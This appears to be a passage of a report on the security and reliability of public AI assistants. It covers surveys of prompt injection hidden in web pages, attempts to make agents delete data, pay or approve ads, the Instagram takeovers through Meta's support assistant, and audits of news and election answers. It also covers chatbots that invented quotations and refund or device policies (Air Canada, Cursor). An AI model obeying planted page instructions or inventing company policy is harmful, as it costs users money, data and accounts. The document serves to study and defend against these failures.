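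Most assistants run on the supplier's servers, so a fix reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. But customers usually cannot tell how long they were exposed or check the fix themselves. They have to trust the supplier's account unless the researchers test the product again, as Blue41 did at bunq.

A repair also tends to close only one route of attack. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company cannot solve indirect injection once and move on, which fits the earlier argument that models cannot enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Suppliers' response times will therefore still matter even if each repair works.

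### Hostile text on the open web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of the public web for hidden instructions to AI tools. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages. Software looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, Google's Gemini model judged whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the first matches were false alarms, because research papers and articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

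Most of the remaining injections were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI tools away. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than the others. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these attempts were unlikely to succeed. It did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks researchers published in 2025.

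The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Three months is also too short to establish a trend. The snapshots vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this.

The scan mostly missed social media, pages that require a login and injections with unusual wording. It could not cover private channels such as the email in EchoLeak or the transfer description at bunq. A low number of serious attacks on public pages is therefore only weak evidence about what arrives in a company's inbox.

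Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also looked for hostile web pages. The researchers describe 12 cases, each found on a real website, and 22 techniques for wording or hiding the hostile text. One page can use many techniques, and neither number is an estimate of how many hostile pages exist. The table groups the 12 cases by Unit 42's severity ratings.

| Severity | Cases | What the text tried to make an AI tool do |
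|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Delete a database; delete files and crash the system; reveal a company's contact data |
| High | 5 | Recommend a site impersonating a betting company; buy a subscription; make a donation; buy running shoes; send $5,000 |
| Medium | 2 | Rate a job applicant as highly qualified; write only praise for a spa |
| Low | 2 | Produce irrelevant text; produce an extremely long reply |

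Unit 42 also describes a page selling military-style glasses, which the team considered a scam. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had worked on an advertisement checker in use.

Of the hostile text that Unit 42 detected, 28.6% was meant only to produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% was meant to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Much of the text was crude, with 37.8% in plain view and 85.2% relying on persuasion, such as a false claim to be an administrator. Unit 42 does not give the total number of detections, so these percentages can't show how common any of the attacks are.

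Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect injection, while Google sees mainly experiments and pranks. The two teams disagree partly because they assess the injected text differently. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks worked, so it rated them by the harm they would do if an assistant followed the instructions. An instruction to delete a database is critical on that scale even if no assistant that reads the page can access a database.

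Google's description seems closer to what most of this text could have achieved in early 2026. The four cases in Unit 42's list that tried to trigger payments deserve more attention, because companies are letting assistants buy things. Both companies have a commercial interest. Palo Alto Networks sells products that block hostile pages, while Google sells assistants that read them and so has a reason to reassure its customers. Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published its own evidence of such attacks in the same week.

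### Criminal interest in the summer of 2026

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. The security company Zscaler has also documented two campaigns on real websites. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that the attackers in both campaigns had first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, which takes more planning than most of the text in Google's scan required.

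Criminals can also simply log in as the user, which may let them search her connected email without any prompt injection. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reports a growing trade in stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike dates the practice to late 2022.

Some thieves want to use the model itself. CrowdStrike observed a criminal group sending nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a company's AI account. Public chatbots can be open to a milder form of this abuse. Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* describes a demonstration in which the security researcher Chema Alonso persuaded a comic shop's assistant to write computer code, which the shop would have paid for.

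CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks involving AI. That figure combines attacks on AI systems with attacks in which criminals used AI to work faster, so it does not show how much attacks on assistants have increased.

### Bias in what gets published

The main flaws were almost certainly real. Companies paid De Ceukelaire for his reports, OpenAI shut down the service that Check Point had identified, and bunq worked with Blue41 on a fix. These cases provide far less evidence about how many assistants have similar flaws.

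Researchers choose products and features where they expect to find flaws, and they seldom list the products where they found none. De Ceukelaire's conference audience would have seen much the same examples whether he had found flaws at eight companies out of ten or eight out of 400. To estimate how common the flaws are, researchers would have to choose assistants at random, test each in the same way and publish every result, including the tests that found no flaw.

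The number of published flaws is also a poor way to compare suppliers. Both of Check Point's findings concerned ChatGPT, as did Tenable's. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes another attack, in which the security company Radware used email to reach data in a user's connected apps. ChatGPT may have many weaknesses, but researchers also get more attention for finding a flaw in such a popular product. A little-known assistant may have no published flaws only because no one has looked for them. A buyer who avoided every supplier with a published flaw would also penalise companies that invite outsiders to test their products.

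Most of those reporting these problems sell protection against them, including Blue41, Check Point, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Radware and CrowdStrike. Axios also notes how eager security companies are to pitch their products. Their predictions and adjectives warrant more caution than their demonstrations, which a supplier can check. Security Arsenal, for example, calls the cross-account flaw "one of the most consequential" attacks of its kind, but it reports no abuse and bases its judgement on what an attacker could have done.

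Other biases could make the problem look smaller than it is. Criminals have no reason to publish a flaw they can still use, and a company that finds one itself may fix it quietly. The absence of known victims is also weak evidence of safety, because these attacks are hard to notice. A bunq customer would have seen a message from her own bank, and a ChatGPT user a normal answer. Someone who loses an account, as in the Instagram takeovers, will probably notice quickly, but someone whose emails an assistant has copied may never find out.

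## Audits of the answers assistants give the public

Auditors can estimate how often assistants give wrong answers, but no one can work out a failure rate from published security flaws. Auditors fix a set of questions in advance, put them to several public products and have people who know the subject grade the answers. Ideally, they repeat the audit later.

In an early audit from 2024, election experts graded AI models' answers to voters' questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the graders judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. Developers have since replaced those models, but auditors still use much the same method.

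### News questions in 14 languages

One of the largest audits so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as who the Pope is or how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 of their journalists graded 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one.

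The journalists looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added views that its source did not express. They counted an accuracy problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and at least one problem, significant or minor, in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers. These included links that did not support the claim and answers with no sources.

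The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant problems. The last two columns come from the counts in the report's appendix. The accuracy column excludes faults in quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
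| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini looks far worse than the others in the first column, almost entirely because of its sourcing. It had the fewest significant errors of fact, and when faults in quotations are added, the rates for all four assistants are between 18% and 22%. Users would therefore have had little reason to avoid Gemini unless they wanted to check its answers, because it often gave them no useful source to check against.

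Many of the errors came from old information. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Copilot also relied on a BBC article from 2006 to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had a significant fault in the quotation. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

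The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra local questions from some broadcasters. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that developers reward guessing. BBC/EBU also cite a repeated audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, false answers rose from 18% to 35% of all questions, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). In 2024, about 26% of the questions that chatbots did answer got a false answer. If they had answered every question with that error rate, false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%, so roughly half of the actual rise may reflect the end of refusals.

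#### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in 2025. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%.

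Two changes in the method make the improvement hard to measure. The BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which probably made the later results worse. But the questions for the larger second round had to be chosen further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories. Assistants struggle with those, so this probably made the later results better.

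The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, one of the German participants. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures. Those figures describe products that no longer exist in that form, and GPT-5 had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model by the time the broadcasters published.

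### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of how ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of AI answer in Google's search handled questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good is a nonprofit founded by Page Gardner. Its contractor, Dewey Digital, took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

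In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that fewer than half of these inaccurate answers (5.9% of the sample) could mislead a voter, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

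OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to draw voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, according to Tech Policy Press, and Anthropic also planned to show banners. A banner can direct voters to a better source, but it doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer.

In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the testers also asked four questions in Spanish. The voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Counting only wrong answers would miss this difference and would favour a product that refused more often.

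Voting is one of the few government services that auditors have tested repeatedly. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time. US states run their own elections, so that website is the best place for a voter to check a date or a rule. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that was not taking place. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in.

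### How strict the graders are

Published failure rates for answers about elections and news range from about 6% to 90%, in large part because studies define failure differently. A Forum AI study gives two very different figures for the same election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that counted incomplete and outdated answers together.

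| Source and subject | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, how to vote | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, how to vote | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix, voting | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Bloomberg Government, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
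| BBC/EBU, news | At least one significant problem | 45% |
| BBC/EBU, news | Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| Bloomberg Government, elections | Poor accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The first row is probably the most useful to a voter, because it is about consequences. A newspaper whose name appears under a false claim has good reason to care about the stricter standards.

An audit's error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or whole answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine. If unsupported claims fall at random, a summary with five claims has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, so this result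 is not necessarily better than that of the broadcasters' audit, in which 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine several pages.

Graders may also have an interest in the result. The EBU and the BBC want publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work, so a high failure rate helps their case. Hiding the assistants' names from the journalists prevented favouritism between products, but not harsh grading of them all. Each broadcaster's project team also checked every significant problem its journalists recorded. This check can remove false alarms but is less likely to find errors that a journalist missed, so careless grading probably did not inflate the 45% by much.

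### Whose questions they are

The broadcasters chose popular searches on which most of them had published something, without considering difficulty or trying to trick the assistants. The rate of significant problems still varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With more questions like the second, the same assistants would have had a much lower average rate.

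Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks. Few ordinary users would add such a request, and it may have caused some of the sourcing faults, since an assistant could fail by attributing a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and puts conversations about elections or voting at 0.51% of US use of Claude's consumer app, or about one in 200. Anthropic expected the share to rise before election day. Claude's error rate on voting questions is therefore almost no guide to how well it handles recipes or spreadsheets, but it matters a good deal to people who ask about voting.

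Auditors usually start each question in a new conversation and grade the first reply. But users can ask again, and Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking an assistant to look at the evidence once more usually gets a better answer. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, citing a project by three researchers, that replies may also depend on who is asking. The researchers were still working out how to analyse their data and thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

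#### Keeping an audit up to date

Auditors can keep their results current by repeating their questions often. A team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to about a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). That is too many to grade by hand. Auditors therefore have to choose between a small set of carefully graded answers that soon goes out of date and a huge set that people can only sample.

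Once companies have seen an audit's questions, repeating them can also exaggerate improvement. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which its AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had updated some responses. A second test with those questions would show an improvement even if the products did no better on anything else. Auditors can avoid this by keeping some questions secret or writing new ones of similar difficulty, though new questions make the rounds harder to compare.

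### Failures that benchmarks miss

A benchmark such as τ-bench gives the assistant a fixed set of documents and a policy that is always current, whereas a public assistant searches a web full of outdated pages. It may read a page correctly and still report a 2006 vaccine trial as news. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors in their voter guides to websites with wrong information, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated.

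Companies' own tests can miss such failures if they stop at an earlier step. In one evaluation, Anthropic sent Claude more than 600 versions of election questions to see whether they triggered a web search. This matters because a model without search has no information about events after its training, but a search that runs as intended can still return the wrong page.

Benchmark rankings also poorly predict which product will do best in an audit. Claude Opus 4.6 completed almost all of the simulated telephone company's tasks, yet Claude had the highest published error rate on voting questions. The voting audit may have used a different Claude model, and carrying out a known procedure is a different skill from finding this year's registration deadline. None of the public audits tested whether an assistant issues the right refund, so a shop that wants to know how its assistant treats customers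 would need its own audit, with questions drawn from its real conversations.

### Assistants compared with search engines and people

A 14% error rate leaves voters worse informed only if they would otherwise have found better information. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters will not spend hours researching at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but was less sure by the summer of 2026 because chatbots had become more accurate.

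NPR and NewsGuard made this comparison directly in July 2026, using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, while NPR collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them produced.

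The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

The standards for the two kinds of tool had to differ. A chatbot had to challenge the story in its own words. A page of search results passed if it had at least one relevant link that did more than repeat the story, even if a user would not have opened it. This probably favoured the search engines, which makes the chatbots' better result more convincing. Google argued that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still contained useful context. With only 30 questions for each product, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so small differences between chatbots mean little.

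False stories planted by governments are also a special case, because fact-checkers have often written about them and a chatbot that searches well can find a rebuttal. The comparison might come out differently for questions about a polling place or a filing deadline, where a search engine can take the user straight to an official page with the answer.

Comparisons with people are even rarer. BBC/EBU acknowledge that all news organisations occasionally make errors of the kind they recorded, but add that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. Their journalists did not grade a sample of the broadcasters' own articles by the same five criteria. Doing so would have shown how much of the 81% was due to the assistants and how much to a demanding standard. T-Tech's researchers did check the claims of human staff, but against the sources available to the assistant. An audit of election offices'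 telephone lines, with the same questions and graders, would give voters a much better idea of what they lose or gain by asking a chatbot.

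## Incidents that harmed customers and how courts and companies responded

Auditors grade answers but never learn what harm a mistake did to the person who received it. Court rulings, breach notices and companies' own admissions give some idea of that harm. In one of the best-documented cases, attackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 through a support assistant that could reset passwords.

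### The Instagram takeovers

Meta began the wide release of its AI support assistant on 19 March 2026, according to an update to its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to add such actions on Instagram. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, at first only in selected cases in the US and Canada.

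Many users needed this help. Recovering a locked Instagram account could previously take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). In December 2025, Meta reported that AI had helped it increase its success rate in recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by more than 30% that year. This was a relative increase, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 13%, for example, or from 60% to 78%.

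Account recovery is also one of the riskiest jobs a company can give an assistant, because the person asking cannot prove their identity by signing in, and anyone who succeeds gains full control of the account.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, describes a flaw in High Touch Support, a recovery tool that people locked out of Instagram could ask to email them a password reset link. The tool should have refused any email address that did not belong to the account, but it sent the link anyway. An outsider could therefore set a new password for someone else's account, log in, read the owner's direct messages, contact details and date of birth, and possibly get into linked accounts.

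Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), written for affected users, dates the takeovers to between 17 April and 31 May. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, the same day that, according to Krebs on Security, word of the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. The publicity probably alerted Meta, after its own monitoring had failed to do so for more than six weeks.

404 Media broke the story the next day in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017, and the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Some attackers used hijacked accounts to post pro-Iranian messages. Others wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and the hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

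Meta's launch announcement had described a different AI system that stopped an account takeover. It detected a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, none of which looked suspicious alone. The letter to Nebraska does not mention this system, which evidently did not stop the Instagram takeovers.

#### Why some reports gave 20,225 accounts and others 34,000

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) page lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents seen by *The New York Times*. According to those documents, the incident affected about 34,000 accounts, and attackers breached about 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

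The two totals measure different things. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. For the remaining 14,000 or so accounts, the attacker may have got a reset but could not log in, though Isaac and Tan do not explain the difference.

Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password this way may have been the real owners. The filing also does not show when in the six weeks the takeovers happened. Isaac and Tan report that hackers discovered the flaw in May, so most of the takeovers may have happened near the end of that period.

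#### Two-factor authentication

According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could not log in to an account with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers also said their method failed against every account with this protection turned on.

Some victims disputed Meta's explanation. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work for Meta, said hackers had taken over a secondary account despite two-factor authentication. CPO Magazine mentions other victims with the same complaint. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a hack, since an owner whose password was changed by a stranger will reasonably think she was hacked, even if the stranger never got in. But that would not explain a real takeover of a protected account,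 so if Wong was right, either Meta's explanation was incomplete or the attacker used another method.

#### Takeovers after the announced fix

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the problem. Both incidents Wong described came after such an announcement, and other users reported new takeovers. Members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that attackers could still reach the service behind it.

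In its letter, Meta contradicts this, saying that on 31 May it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from its live systems and cancelled all outstanding reset links. Some of the later reports may have come from people who had lost their accounts earlier but only just noticed. Other users may have mistaken Meta's own password reset notices for an attack. Stone warned that some users would receive these notices as the company secured their accounts. Meta's version is self-reported, but it is somewhat more credible than that of anonymous Telegram users because a false statement to an attorney general could have legal consequences.

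Some victims found it much easier to get help than others. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* reports that Wong recovered an account in five to ten minutes. Other people told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human, and CPO Magazine quotes a user who spent six hours trying to get help and received four broken links from the support assistant. Few customers have Wong's contacts or expertise, so difficulty getting help was probably more typical.

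#### The shutdown and the notices

Meta required everyone potentially affected to pass a security check and choose a new password. It wrote to attorneys general on 5 June, and Maine's listing gives 19 June as the date of the notice to consumers. In the notice, Meta advised users to switch on two-factor authentication and said it had fixed the bug. Maine's listing also shows that Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

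According to the internal documents, Meta decided to shut down only one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and keep its other AI support products running. Some headlines implied a broader shutdown. In the same period, Meta launched a chatbot agent that can handle bookings and transactions for other businesses.

### A fooled assistant or a missing check

Meta's lawyers wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug "in a separate code path". Stone told *The New York Times* that some internal checks had failed, but not because of the AI agent. Most press accounts describe the incident differently. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot, and experts who spoke to Reuters classified the attack as prompt injection.

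The evidence favours Meta's account of the immediate cause. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the link to the wrong address, so the error did not depend on an attacker fooling the support bot. Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection. He criticised Meta for connecting the bot to a process that let it hand over an account in a single exchange.

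But this explanation does not clear Meta of responsibility for the design. If the assistant did what Meta intended, Meta intended a chat with an unidentified person to lead to a password reset, with a software check as the main barrier. Meta apparently did not test whether the check worked. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". His description fits both Meta's account of the bug and the critics' view of the design.

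What Meta should do next depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause was a missing check, Meta can add it and bring the tool back, as it promised in its letter. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that this is not enough. Meta has probably blocked this tactic, he writes, but there are many others, and no company can block the whole class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

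Schneier's conclusion seems too strong for a simple password reset, because ordinary software can ensure that the link goes only to the address already on file, however an attacker manipulates the model.

However, that check also turns away honest users who have lost both their password and their email account. The security blog quoted by Krebs on Security assumed that Meta had built the assistant partly to reconnect lost email addresses. No rule about the address on file can help these users, so someone has to weigh other evidence of identity. Schneier's objection is much stronger in such cases, because an attacker who can persuade the model has passed the only check.

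A company could give those cases to its staff, but support employees fall for the same kind of persuasion, as Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security. The choice depends on how often and how quickly staff and the automated tool each hand accounts to impostors. Everyone who hears of a flaw in an automated tool can exploit it, while an employee makes such mistakes one call at a time.

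### An airline and an invented discount rule

An assistant can cost a customer money even when no attacker is involved. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket date. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

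Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada refused the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline later offered a coupon for 200 Canadian dollars, which Moffatt turned down. Moffatt then took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

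In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

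The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it had been careless in making the statement
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this had caused a loss

Rivers found that a company must take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot is accurate, and that Air Canada had not done so. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

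He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The sum was trivial for an airline, and the case became famous because of the airline's defence. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was quite possibly a scripted bot with a badly written reply. The tribunal's reasoning applies to either kind of chatbot. If a company is responsible for a prewritten answer that someone could have checked before launch, it can hardly be less responsible for an answer that a model makes up.

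The requirement of carelessness could matter more in future cases. A company that had tested its assistant thoroughly, corrected known errors and kept its documents up to date might argue that a rare hallucination did not result from negligence. If that argument succeeded, the customer would bear the loss even though the company had chosen to use the assistant.

### A support reply that invented a policy

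In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI programming tool made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" said this was expected because a subscription covered only one device.

Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI assistant. The user posted the exchange on Reddit. Programmers often work on several machines, and a number of them announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote that customers were free to use several machines and that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot". A change meant to make logins more secure had apparently caused the problem. The company refunded the user who had complained and said it would start labelling AI replies to support emails.

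The false answer was convincing because it explained something customers could see for themselves. They also had no better source to check, since people normally ask a company's support desk about its policies. With a label, they would have known to be more careful, but they would still have needed a person or an official page to confirm the rule.

A lawsuit like Moffatt's would have achieved little in the Cursor case, because customers who cancelled their subscriptions over a nonexistent rule had lost very little money. Cursor itself lost the most. Customers' public anger gave the company a reason to respond, which the law probably would not have done.

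### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Moffatt and Cursor's users had chosen to consult the companies whose assistants misled them, but an assistant can also harm people who have never used it, by making false statements about them to others.

Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked two Munich publishers to fraud. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a false claim that a publishing house ran subscription scams and kept changing its name. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction prohibiting Google from repeating the claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The fine does not compensate for harm already done.

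Under German law, a search engine that lists someone else's defamatory page is normally liable only if it fails to act after learning of a clear violation. The EU's Digital Services Act gives similar protection to companies that store other people's content. According to the headnotes to LG München I (2026), neither protection applies to AI Overviews because the summaries are Google's own content, so Google is directly liable for them even without a prior warning.

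According to PPC Land, the court gave three grounds. The summaries use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave the victim of a machine-generated false statement without a legal remedy. A publisher can normally sue the author of a false web page, but here no such page existed.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the summaries themselves. The argument is weaker here than it was for Air Canada, because a publisher cannot make strangers check what they read about it, whereas Moffatt could have checked the answer by following a link. Besides, a summary is useful mainly because it saves people from opening the sources.

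Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. In June it announced an appeal against the German ruling, saying the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The Decoder notes that Google did not explain how to distinguish these errors from AI Overviews in general.

German courts disagree about this. In early June, a Berlin court decided in a different context that AI Overviews are just another form of search result, so Google has only limited, indirect liability. Google will probably rely on that decision in its appeal. Even a final decision on the Munich injunction would not settle the matter nationally, because only an ordinary lawsuit, not an interim proceeding, can reach the Federal Court of Justice.

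If the Munich view prevails, it may change little for shops and banks, which are already responsible for what their own websites tell customers. It matters much more for companies whose assistants answer questions about anyone and anything. These companies cannot check every statement about every business in advance, so they would have to reduce false claims, decline more questions about named companies or accept the cost of some lawsuits.

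### Treating the assistant as the company's agent

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an assistant is an agent of the company that operates it. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else. If a shop employee promises a refund and the customer has good reason to think that staff may do so, the shop usually has to honour the promise, even if the employee misread the policy. Under Schneier and Sanders's view, the same would apply if a model misread the policy and promised the refund.

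This has a practical advantage over the route Moffatt took, because the customer would not have to prove that the company had been careless, which is difficult without access to its tests or instructions. The operator also has more control over the risk than anyone else involved, because it decides what the assistant may promise, which documents it reads and when a person takes over.

The strongest reply is that a language model differs from an employee in ways that matter to this rule. Employees understand that some promises are absurd and can lose their jobs for making them, but a model may make such promises, and customers can experiment with it in private until it does. Reuters mentions a Chevrolet dealership where someone manipulated the bot into offering a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. If every such statement were binding, companies might go back to scripted bots or remove their assistants.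 That could leave customers worse off overall, given that T-Tech's assistant made errors in far fewer conversations than the script it replaced.

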